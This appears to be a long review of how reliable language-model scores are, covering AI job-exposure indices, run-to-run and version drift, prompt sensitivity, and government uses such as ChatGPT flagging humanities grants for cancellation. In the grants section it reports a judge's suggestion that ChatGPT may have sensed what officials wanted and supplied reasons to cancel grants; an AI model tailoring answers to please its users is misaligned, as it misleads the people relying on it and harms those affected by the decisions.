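The 2023 rubric requires a single category for each task, which can turn a small difference in probabilities into a large difference in score. Suppose one model gives a task a 55% probability of being E2 and 45% of being E0, and another model gives the reverse. If each model's more likely category determines the score, the task gets 0.5 from the first model and 0 from the second. If the scores are weighted by probability, they are 0.275 and 0.225. A model that favors E0 on thousands of borderline tasks will therefore have a much lower average under single-category scoring.

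Henseke and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the tasks with the older rubric. These ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.57 with its earlier ones, lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models. Its average score rose to 0.54, higher than that of any of the nine. The many ties between tasks in the same category lower the correlation somewhat, but changing the question seems to have mattered more than changing the model. A more specific rubric may also help models agree on the overall level of scores. The average scores of the three models behind Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's reinforcement-learning index differed far less than those of the nine.

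Henseke and colleagues' use of percentile ranks probably explains the stability of their results better than their choice of models does, because ranks remove every difference in scale. They used more models, from a longer period, and still found averages that differed only 1.6-fold. Ogut and Yin found similar stability after standardizing the original rubric's scores, which suggests that much of the instability in the individual-level estimates came from scale.

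Using ranks or standardized scores does not make every analysis robust to the choice of model. Henseke and colleagues used ranks throughout, and their telework-adjusted result still depended on the model. The county estimates and the telework-adjusted adverts may have the same weakness, because both rely on finer differences than the broad one between office and manual work. "Highly fragile" is therefore a fair description of average exposure and of analyses like these, but it overstates how much the order of occupations changes.

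### What a stable ranking can support

All nine models in the British study rate professionals and managers as far more exposed than warehouse and construction laborers. A ministry could use any of them to tell which of these groups has more exposed work, but it could not rely on any one of them for the number of highly exposed workers. The models' estimates of that share range from 0.1% to 38%, or from about 30,000 to 11 million of Britain's nearly 30 million workers. A retraining budget based on that number would depend almost entirely on which model the ministry used.

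Changing the rubric's threshold has a similar effect. When Henseke and colleagues raised the required time saving from a quarter to a half, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was still about 0.90.

Exact ranks near the top are also uncertain. Research and development managers had the highest average rank of 78 occupations, but one model ranked them 11th. Media professionals ranged from 1st to 15th. The three lowest occupations ranked in the bottom eight under every model. A program for the most exposed third of occupations would therefore include mostly the same people whichever model did the scoring, but a program for the top five occupations would not.

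In the op-ed *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, Yin advises policymakers not to base retraining or education plans on one model's estimate, and asks researchers to publish the range of estimates across models. This is sensible, but if all the models share the same bias, the range will be narrow and falsely reassuring.

There is also some doubt about what the stable ranking measures. Ogut and Yin built an index from 232 ordinary job characteristics in O*NET, without using any AI-exposure scores. Jobs scored high if they needed reading comprehension, programming and email, and low if they needed strength and manual dexterity. The index's rank correlation with their combined exposure score was 0.87. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that the 2023 scores largely capture how much mental work a job involves, and that studies using them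 should control for it.

If Rai is right, models may agree because office work is easy to tell from manual work. Any trend that affects office jobs, such as remote work or high interest rates, could then look like an effect of AI. Controlling for mental work would help separate AI's effect from these trends, but would probably make the estimate more sensitive to which language model is used, as the telework control did.

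The scores partly track reported AI use. Henseke and colleagues found that British workers with higher scores were more likely to report using AI, and about two-thirds of that relationship remained after they controlled for nine older exposure measures. In the US, Ogut and Yin's combined score had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with reported AI use across 333 occupations. Some mismatch between scores and use is to be expected, because people may not use a tool that could help them.

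### Scores based on evidence about AI

The 2023 method asks a model for its opinion without giving it any evidence. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes Yin and colleagues' objection that "the approach is circular", because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument. One proposed remedy is to supply the model with evidence. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi argued for this in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), and later tested it in *Who Counts as Exposed?*

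They collected about 53,000 news articles and research abstracts, and gave each model up to five relevant passages per task, along with facts about working conditions, such as how often the job requires face-to-face discussion. The model had to divide the task into two to five steps and base its label on the step that takes the most time. Seven open-weight models from six developers labeled 18,796 occupation-task pairs in this way, and then again without the additional material.

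The material lowered the scores, and the number of US workers in occupations with an average score above 0.5 fell from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. This may well be an improvement, but the study has no human labels that could confirm it. Mouchel and colleagues also added the passages, the working conditions and the instructions at the same time, so the drop might have little to do with the evidence itself.

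The new material did not improve the ranking of tasks. Mouchel and colleagues checked how often a task that people use Claude for ranked above one that they do not. The new models ranked such pairs correctly 81% of the time without the material and 80% with it, compared with 77% for the 2023 labels. Some of their advantage over those labels came from averaging seven models, which produces a finer scale with fewer ties.

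Even when given the same passages as evidence, the models still disagreed on the level of exposure, with average scores ranging from 0.21 to 0.37. Each model labeled every task only once, so we can't tell from the study how much of the variation would recur between runs. The articles also cover office work much better than physical work, so a low score for a manual job may partly reflect a lack of reporting.

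The new index is less sensitive to δ, though. This table shows how many million US workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5:

| δ, the weight on E2 and E3 | GPT-4 labels from 2023 | With evidence | With evidence, adjusted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

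GPT-4 had put 41% of tasks in E2 or E3, while the newer models put 12% to 24% there, so the weight applies to fewer tasks. Even so, the count of exposed workers more than triples between the first row and the last, and whether the new index gives a higher or lower count than the old one depends on the row. Mouchel and colleagues recommend publishing the main results under several weights, which would take almost no extra work.

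### Scores based on usage logs

Another approach is to look at what people already use AI for. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, matches anonymized conversations and other Claude traffic to O*NET tasks. Its usage score for a task works like this:

- 0 if the task has fewer than 100 observations
- 0 if its score from the 2023 GPT-4 labels is below 0.5
- otherwise a number from 0.5 to 1, which is higher when people hand over the work to Claude instead of using it as an assistant

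The new measure therefore still depends on GPT-4's 2023 labels. A task labeled E0 scores 0 no matter how often people now use Claude for it. The cutoff also makes the score unstable for less common tasks. A task with 99 observations scores 0, but one more observation could raise its score to 0.5 or higher.

Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match had a score above 0. A zero might mean AI cannot help, but it might also mean that workers use ChatGPT or a specialized legal tool instead of Claude, or that their employer does not allow AI. People can also use AI for a task that the rubric does not count as exposed. For example, someone may use Claude to draft a short report within a task that consists mostly of other work.

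Measures based on usage logs also depend on a language model, because the conversations have to be matched to tasks. Henseke and colleagues compared their exposure scores with Claude usage, using 630 groups of conversations. Tasks one unit higher in exposure were 0.51 units higher in usage when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the matching, 0.58 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 0.39 with a simpler program that compares the meaning of texts. The relationship was positive in all three cases, but its size depended on how the conversations were matched.

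Mouchel and colleagues also tried using the logs to weight their seven models. The procedure gave 51% of the weight to Qwen3, the model with the lowest scores, because nearly all usage scores are 0 and low scores fit them best. That share varied between 50% and 63% depending on how many tasks with positive usage the fit included.

That adjustment would change who gets help. A program for occupations scoring above 0.5 would cover 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of US workers under the 2023 labels, but only 0.5% under the usage-adjusted index. For the highest-paid fifth, the share would rise from 34% to 38%. Claude's users are concentrated in computing and other knowledge work, so the adjustment favors models that give low scores wherever Claude has few users. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the unadjusted version for describing what AI can do.

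Usage data have nevertheless entered public estimates of job risk. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, by Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, combines Claude and Microsoft Copilot usage in a map of American metropolitan areas. The methodology gives Abilene, for example, an exposure score of 0.50.

Combining different kinds of measures may be more useful than replacing one with another. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Frank and colleagues in which no single exposure score predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of several explained about 30% of the variation between occupations. The scores came from different methods and often correlated only weakly, so each could add information. Combining scores from nine language models that use the same rubric would add much less.

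## Which choices move the scores: model, version, wording or random sampling

In the job-exposure studies, switching models changed the scores much more than rerunning the same model did. Researchers can remove some of this variation by fixing the settings, staying with one version, writing better prompts or moving to newer models, but nobody has yet removed all of it.

### Why output can differ at temperature zero

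Identical requests often get different replies even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token, because the probabilities shift slightly. Computers round after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice leaves 1.00, because each result is rounded down. Adding the two 0.004s first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01.

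A language model adds up many numbers for every token, and the order in which it adds them can affect rounding. Vendors process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order, as Camuffo and colleagues explain. If two labels are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is more probable. In a long reply, one changed word also changes the probabilities of all the words after it.

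*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) demonstrated this on a private server. Gemma 4 31B, a model with public weights, read documents about blood glucose meters and labelled them by whether they met a requirement. When the server handled eight requests at once, the reply varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the label varied on five. With software that stops the batch from affecting the model's sums, each prompt got the same reply every time, though the job took 18% longer. Even then, moving the system to a different type of graphics processor changed 30 of the 650 labels whose prompts had stayed the same.

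Customers of commercial models have no such control. Suzuki sent the 70 prompts to seven commercial models, each through two services, five times a day for two days. All 14 combinations gave differing replies to at least one prompt, and in 12 of them at least one label changed. Eight of the 14 rejected a temperature of 0, and four others, all from Google, accepted it but ignored it.

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0. Within a day, its full reply varied on 31 prompts through Anthropic's service but on only two through Amazon's. Its label changed on four prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's, a difference small enough to be chance. Suzuki also reduced reasoning as far as possible in the eight cases that allowed it, and labels changed on more prompts in seven of them.

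One requirement was that a manufacturer test at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "satisfied" in one run, citing a study with ten meters. In another it answered "not satisfied", citing a different study that tested each of five meters only twice. In the other three runs it could not determine the answer. This variation between runs has little effect on an average over thousands of documents, but it would matter a lot to that manufacturer.

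Where a vendor offers temperature 0, how much it reduces variation in scores depends on the model. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, had five models score a company chatbot's answers ten times at temperatures of 0 and 1. Temperature 0 almost eliminated the variation for Gemini 2.5 Flash and reduced it for GPT-4o, but had little effect for two Claude models.

### Models that change or disappear

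Many vendors offer dated versions of a model, called snapshots, which should stay the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested this by sending identical prompts to a GPT-4.1 snapshot in September 2025 and again a year later. The model read a startup pitch and decided how much money to invest. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied, giving 216 profiles, and Facchini ran each one 25 times.

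The results are in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received more than founders from less prestigious universities, but the difference fell from 0.47 in 2025 to 0.37 in 2026. Founders with French names had an advantage of 0.30 over those with White American names in 2025 and none in 2026.

A joint test of nine such effects showed a significant change (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the sample. When Facchini reran the prompts five weeks later, the results were close to those of September 2026, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the change over the year.

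Vendors can change a model's safety filters, default settings or hardware without changing its name. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had done this or had replaced the model. The 2025 records also lack the model name the server reported, so the saved code is the only evidence of which model answered.

Two other studies found changes within months. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one measure of bias halved between June and August while a related one did not change. The model also reasoned before answering in 59% of the June runs and in all of the later runs. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reran a GPT-4o snapshot after a month, and an effect that had averaged 1.18 over eight runs was exactly 0 in all eight new ones. The study attributes this to an unannounced update, but identical zeros could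 also come from a technical fault, such as software misreading a new reply format.

Often a study can't be rerun because the model is no longer available. Facchini tested four models in 2025. By June 2026, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the company hosting DeepSeek-V3.1 had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. From October 2026, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash still worked, but Google sent them to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Vendors promise between zero and six months' notice, which is shorter than many research projects.

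Replacing a model with its successor can also make the same bias harder to find. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 percentage points more often, but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. A researcher who looked only at the amounts would conclude that the bias had shrunk. Across all ten models and 16 runs, founders from elite universities always received more, so the direction of this finding was much more stable than its size.

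*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that public weights solve the version problem, because researchers can keep running the same copy of a model. This is the best option for scores that must be reproducible years later, although Suzuki's results show that researchers should also record the hardware and software. For hosted models, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes sending the same questions daily or weekly to detect unannounced changes. This monitoring would have to track each important comparison separately, because an overall average can miss a change like the one in the yes-no study.

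### How order, scales and definitions shift a reply

A model computes the probability of its answer from everything in the prompt, including the order of the categories and the names of the labels. Changing details that a person might regard as layout can therefore change that probability.

Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* tested such effects on models from around early 2025. Asked to choose between "Response A" and "Response B", eight models picked B about 61% of the time. A small change to the labels, such as writing "(A)" and "(B)", could move that share by 5 to 10 percentage points. With those labels, telling the models to avoid position bias increased their preference for the second option by over 5 points. One model scored an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, but 4 when it also scored other criteria.

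The scale had an even larger effect. The same text averaged 1.68 for sexism on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E. Padolsey suggests that models have learned from things like star ratings that high numbers are good, which leads them to understate bad traits. But the letter scale also ran in the opposite direction, with A as the most sexist, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from replacing numbers with letters.

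Definitions matter because models fill in what the rubric leaves open. In Lau's study, a chatbot could not supply a diagram that a user had asked for and explained why. The Gemini models gave this answer full marks for completeness because it explained the limitation, while GPT-4o gave it half marks because it suggested no alternatives. The rubric defined completeness as covering the information needed to respond, which left unclear how to score a refusal. A sentence on scoring refusals would probably have settled this, so a better prompt can remove this kind of disagreement.

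### Essay prompts that suited only one model

Better prompts would be easier to write if the same advice worked for every model. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, tested this on 153 psychology essays from three British universities. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored every essay with 27 prompts, which combined three choices:

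- **Criteria:** no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric
- **Calibration:** nothing, information about how marks are usually distributed, or that information plus a warning that language models bunch their scores in the middle
- **Strategy:** a direct score, separate judgments of three aspects of the essay, or a grade band first and then an exact mark

Corsi and colleagues compared the scores with human marks using the root mean square error, which measures the typical gap in marks and gives extra weight to large gaps. They calculated how much of the variation in error across the 27 prompts came from each choice. For Gemini, the criteria accounted for 57%. Strategy accounted for 35% for GPT and 32% for Claude, and calibration for another 24% for Claude. The other choices had no significant effect.

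These figures are imprecise because there are only 27 prompts per model. The 35% for GPT, for example, has a 95% interval from 8% to 60%. A choice can also be statistically significant for one model and not for another even when its true effect is the same for both. The evidence therefore suggests, but does not establish, that models need different prompts.

The best prompt also differed between universities. At two of them, the most accurate combination of model and prompt included the full rubric, but at the third it included no rubric. At the first university, the best combination had an error of 5.8 marks and the worst had an error of 10.9, which is higher than the 7.0 that would have come from giving every essay the average mark. The best result came from Gemini and the worst from Claude, so the gap is not purely an effect of wording. Corsi and colleagues also picked the best and worst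 combinations using the same essays they used to measure the errors, which exaggerates the gap. They have set aside another 611 essays for a fairer test.

### Dividing up the variation

To decide where to spend effort, researchers need to know how much each choice contributes. Messing uses generalizability theory, a method that psychologists developed for human tests and raters. Researchers score the same items under many combinations of prompt and model, then estimate how much of the variance comes from each source. A simplified version of the formula for an average score is:

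variance of the average = items/N + prompts/V + models/M + (items × models)/(N × M) + (prompts × models)/(V × M) + reruns/(N × V × M × R)

Each word stands for the variance from that source. N, V and M are the numbers of items, prompt versions and models, and R is the number of runs per combination. "Items × models" is the variance from models disagreeing about particular items, beyond overall differences in strictness. Messing's full formula also includes temperature and some smaller terms.

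Scoring more items reduces only the terms that the formula divides by N. Suppose incidents get severity scores from 0 to 1, and the variance is 0.09 between incidents, 0.01 between models and 0.02 between reruns. With one model and 100 incidents, the standard error of the average is √(0.0009 + 0.01 + 0.0002), or about 0.105. With 10,000 incidents it is still about 0.100, because the 0.01 between models stays the same. A researcher who ignored the variance between models would report a standard error of 0.003. Averaging over three models would reduce the standard error from 0.100 to about 0.058.

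Messing treats the model as a deliberate choice rather than a random draw, so the model's effect on scores shrinks only if researchers average over several models. Otherwise, they should report how the result changes with the model.

Messing first applied the method to the 141 chatbot responses mentioned at the start. Three models judged whether each response was safe, with five prompt wordings and three temperatures, eight times per combination. The variance of the average rating came from these sources:

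| Source | Share of variance | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of judging model | 43.8% | More models |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% | More items |
| Models disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% | More items or models |
| Wording that affects models differently | 12.4% | More prompts or models |
| Wording that affects all models alike | Under 0.5% | More prompts |
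| Reruns | Under 0.5% | More of anything |

Reruns contribute so little because their effect averages out over thousands of calls, but they were a large source of variation in single responses. The wording mattered mainly because models reacted to it differently, which fits the essay study.

In this test and another on political ideology, standard errors that ignored the choice of model and prompt were 53% to 70% too small. Using three models and three prompts, without any reruns, would reduce the standard error by 49% compared with a single model and prompt, at nine times the cost. Running the full set of combinations eight times would reduce it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

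Messing also tested the method on 4,676 comparisons of chatbot answers that people had voted on. A 95% interval based on one model and one prompt contained the average over all models and prompts only 78% of the time with samples of 2,000 comparisons, though it did reasonably well with samples of 100. The larger samples narrowed the interval around that one configuration's result, which differed slightly from the overall average.

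Averaging over three models and five prompts also made the scores more accurate. When the models rated answers from 1 to 5, agreement with the human votes rose from 67.0% to 72.5%. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the scores share.

Researchers can run a small pilot to estimate each source's share of the variance in their own task. Messing's quick-start version runs 30 items through three prompts five times each, for about 450 calls. But it uses a single model, so it can't measure the variance between models, which was the largest source in the safety test. Adding two more models would bring the total to 1,350 calls, which is still cheap for short texts.

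### Simulated survey respondents

Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (2026), had models answer survey questions as if they were voters. This differs from scoring real items such as essays or incident reports, which contain evidence for their scores. A simulated voter is only a short description, so the answer depends much more on what the model learned in training. No answer is correct for an invented person either, so researchers can compare only the totals with real surveys.

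The study defined 2,592 combinations of choices across six models and analyzed 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies. The choices included the model, the description of the voter, the framing of the question, the temperature and the number of worked examples. Simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the expected direction in 95% of cases on two of the questions and 83% on the third.

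The choice of model had the most influence on two of the three questions. On the third, gun control, the framing of the question explained 16.0% of the variance in answers and the model 6.5%. The direction of the gap between the parties in the models' answers was more reliable than its size. On the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the gap was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as in the real survey.

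### Why studies rank the choices differently

McLaren, Cross and colleagues point out in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (2026) that most evaluations test only one model or configuration, so they cannot compare these sources of variation. Studies that do compare them often seem to contradict each other. In Messing's safety test, wording effects shared by all models explained under 0.5% of the variance. When researchers relabeled data from 21 published studies, the type of prompt accounted for under 1% of the explained variation in wrong conclusions. Yet Camuffo and colleagues reported shifts of 12 to 85 percentage points.

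Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a change of wording. Messing allowed only prompts that kept the same task, rubric and answer format, while some of Camuffo and colleagues' prompts asked a different question or gave the model a different role. The definition also mattered in another of Messing's tests, which used multiple-choice exam questions. Differences among four wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it ran over the length limit. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

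The percentage of variation that a choice explains also depends on which variation researchers measure. In the essay study, the criteria explained 57% of the difference in error between Gemini's prompts but only 1.5% of the variance in its scores for individual essays. The choice of criteria largely determined which prompts worked well, but scores varied far more between essays than between prompts.

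The mix of items matters for the same reason. About 94% of the ratings in Messing's safety test were "safe", so the items differed little and the judging models accounted for a large share of the variance. The exam questions varied much more in difficulty and accounted for about 80% of the variance.

Some studies measure score levels, and others measure ranks or conclusions. Henseke and colleagues' reliability figures for nine models ignore constant gaps between models, so they make the choice of model look less important than Messing's method would.

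### What the newest models show

Suzuki's October 2026 test covers some of the most recent models. Through OpenAI's own service, GPT-6 Astra changed its label on six of the 70 prompts within a day, and any two runs disagreed about 5% of the time. Through Anthropic's service, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 prompts, and two runs disagreed about 8% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a label within a day, but it changed one or two labels between days, depending on the service. With only five runs a day, Suzuki could easily have missed rarer changes.

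Newer models were not consistently more stable. Through Google's developer service, Gemini 3.8 Flash's full reply varied on 14 prompts, compared with 52 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But through Anthropic's service, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed its label on 13 prompts, compared with four for Haiku 4.5. The increase is probably in part because Haiku 5.5 does not accept a temperature of 0 and usually reasons before it answers.

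Facchini repeated the startup test on several new models after five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for founders from elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88, although its name and settings had not changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference halved from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run, so the model may simply be unstable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large showed no significant change.

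The evidence on wording comes from older models. Corsi and colleagues tested models from early 2026 or before, and Padolsey tested models from around early 2025. None of these studies included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

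## Grants, contracts and official skills data

In March 2025, two US officials used ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel. In April 2026, the British government published a classification of skills that relies on scores from GPT-5.4. The British team noticed that the scores changed from run to run and rewrote the prompt. The US officials apparently never checked whether ChatGPT's answers changed, although more consistent answers would have prevented few of the cancellations.

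### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds books, archives, documentaries and teaching. In early April 2025, the government canceled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in the resulting lawsuits, described how this happened in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had rated every grant since 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection to DEI and similar subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body Trump created in 2025, then took over the review.

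Fox gave ChatGPT the descriptions of the 1,162 grants that staff had rated "not applicable", according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told ChatGPT to respond in less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" and then explaining its answer. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

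Staff had rated whether grants promoted DEI, but Fox asked ChatGPT whether they related to it at all, which is a broader test. ChatGPT also had to answer before explaining, so unless it reasoned beforehand, the explanation could justify the answer but not improve it.

ChatGPT flagged as DEI a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also flagged a project to digitize old anatomy books with paper flaps, because the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Both were errors even by Fox's own standard, which counted a grant as DEI if it was about a particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. If the prompt had included that definition, ChatGPT would probably have passed the plastics project, but it would still have flagged an anthology of Jewish writers' stories about the Holocaust.

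Fox combined ChatGPT's flags with the staff's and had a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants by March 17, five days after he first met the agency's leaders. The court filings show that this is the combined total, although Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT alone had flagged 1,057 of 1,163 proposals. The figure of 1,163 probably includes the spreadsheet's header row.

ChatGPT's own count was probably between 700 and 760. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives 1,477 canceled grants and about 40 that survived, or 1,517 in total. Subtracting the 1,162 that went to ChatGPT leaves 355 that staff had flagged, and subtracting those from 1,057 leaves about 700. The memorandum also mentions roughly 400 grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, which would put ChatGPT's count at about 760. If all these lists cover the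 same grants, the groups were roughly as follows:

| Grants | Approximate number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by staff | 300–355 | Canceled |
| Flagged only by ChatGPT | 700–760 | Canceled |
| Flagged by neither | 400–460 | Canceled, except for about 40 |

The surviving grants were presumably among those ChatGPT had not flagged, because Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be kept. DOGE treated the unflagged grants as wasteful unless they fit the new administration's priorities. A grant that got a "No" from ChatGPT therefore had only about a one-in-ten chance of surviving. If ChatGPT had answered "No" every time, the same survival rate would have saved about 70 more grants. The real number would probably have been lower, because most of the survivors were archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. For most grants, ChatGPT's answer changed the recorded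 reason for the cancellation but not the outcome.

DOGE overruled the human judgments it had. Every "Yes" from ChatGPT contradicted a staff rating, although the difference between "promote" and "relate at all" explains some of the disagreement. On April 1, Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, asked Fox to spare grants whose listed rationale showed no DEI component. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request.

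McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have detected that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is possible, but ChatGPT also answered "no" several hundred times, so it was not simply agreeing with them. Her account mentions no repeat run, second model or comparison with full applications, so the stability of the answers is unknown.

In the earlier tests on medical-device documents, two runs of the same recent model disagreed on about 5% to 8% of labels. At that rate, a second run would have changed between 58 and 93 of the 1,162 answers, though the total number of flags might have barely changed. Switching models would probably have changed more answers. The spreadsheet of descriptions and answers is among the court exhibits listed by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), so researchers could put the same prompt to several models and count how many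 answers change.

### A ruling about speech and authority

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs and permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. McMahon based the ruling on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of legal authority, not on whether ChatGPT's answers were stable.

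Congress gave the power to award these grants to the agency's chair, with advice from a council of private citizens, and gave DOGE no power over them. McMahon also found that the grants support scholars' own speech, so the First Amendment bars the government from withdrawing them because it dislikes the scholars' views. Her third ground was the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

The judge accepted that some of ChatGPT's answers identified subjects that people commonly associate with DEI, while others plainly did not. The cancellations violated free speech whether or not the answers were accurate, because DOGE canceled the grants for the viewpoint it thought they expressed, so the government would have lost even with a perfectly accurate and stable classifier.

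The government argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT, not from the government. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", as quoted by SDNY Blog, a legal blog. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether the rationales made sense. Other courts do not have to follow a district judge's ruling, but the reasoning would apply to any agency that chooses its own configuration.

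Unstable scores would matter more under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. An agency must examine the relevant data and satisfactorily explain its decision, which would be hard to do with an answer that might change on the next run. The plaintiffs originally made a claim under this law but did not rely on it when they asked for judgment, and McMahon declined to take jurisdiction over it. The case therefore left open whether an agency may base a decision on an untested language-model score.

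The government disclosed how it had used ChatGPT only after a court order. It first produced 27 documents as its complete record, none of which covered generative AI. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, it produced about 3,700 more, including the prompt and the answers. Grantees had received nearly identical termination letters with no explanation specific to their projects, and they could not have challenged ChatGPT's answers without knowing that those answers existed.

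### Britain's skills classification

The UK Standard Skills Classification links 3,350 occupational skills to occupations, tasks and areas of knowledge. Its prototype gave each pair of occupation and skill a single importance score. The methodology, *Appendix B* (2026), reports that when the team tried to produce similar scores for the final version, the same prompt on the same data gave "significantly different scores", even with GPT-5.4.

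The team's explanation is that the occupations are broad. Application developers, for example, use different programming languages and software, so a skill can be essential in one job and irrelevant in another with the same title. Suppose one developer in five uses a certain web framework, and for those who do, it has an importance of 90 out of 100. A score of 90 would then be reasonable, but so would the average over all developers:

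average importance = 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 0 = 18

If a model interprets the question differently from one run to the next, its scores will be very different even though its assessment of the job has not changed.

With the new prompt, the model therefore gives two numbers. The first is the probability that a role in the occupation requires the skill (20% in the example). The second is how important the skill is to competence in the roles that require it (90 in the example). The team reports that these scores were significantly more consistent.

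The new scores also agreed better than the prototype's with a sample of independent ratings, which suggests that they became more accurate as well. This improvement could come from the new prompt or from other changes the team made. The team had found GPT-5.4 noticeably more accurate on a sample of links than the GPT-4.1 outputs used in the prototype, and regenerated all the links with it. It also updated the occupation descriptions and drew up new lists of skills for the model to score. The gain in consistency is easier to credit to the new prompt, because the single score had been unstable with GPT-5.4 too.

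*Appendix B* includes the prompt but leaves out most of what a user would need to judge how stable the scores are:

- how far the scores moved between runs, before and after the repair
- how many runs the team compared, and whether the published scores come from one run or an average
- how many links the team checked, who made the independent ratings, and how strongly they correlated with the scores
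- the dated version of GPT-5.4 and its settings

These details matter because the team used cutoffs to decide which links to publish. For example, it dropped a link between a qualification and an area of knowledge if GPT-5.4 gave a probability below 50% that students would learn a significant amount about the subject. A link that averages 53% over many runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points, would fall below the cutoff in about 27% of them. If the team scored such a link only once, a user who finds it missing cannot tell whether its score was far below 50% or just under it.

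Errors can also arise before scoring, because GPT-5.4 scored only the skills on a list of candidates for each occupation. To build these lists, the team used a separate program to compare the meanings of skill and occupation descriptions, then added any of the 30 best matches from the prototype that were missing. If a list left out a relevant skill, GPT-5.4 never scored it, and rerunning the scoring prompt would not reveal the gap.

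The team inspected unusual results by hand, compared its skills with those in job adverts, and manually reviewed which skills to label as green. It also warns others not to reuse a prompt it wrote for GPT-4o in May 2024, because newer models could do better with an improved one. Rerunning the final prompt ten times for 50 occupations would be a useful stability test, showing the typical spread of the scores and how many links cross a cutoff.

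### Scoring the quality of research

In the NEH case, a funder used a model to withdraw grants that experts had already approved. Models could also help decide which research to fund, or assess the quality of published research. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) mentions two practical uses: filtering out weaker grant applications, for which it cites a 2024 paper by Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, and replacing citation counts when institutions evaluate articles.

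The study tested how much the prompt affects the scores a model gives to articles. Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized open model, scored 2,780 health and life sciences articles from their titles and abstracts, ten times with each of 58 similar prompts. The articles were part of the Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research. The model received the REF's instructions to expert reviewers for grading originality, significance and rigor from 1* (nationally recognized) to 4* (world-leading).

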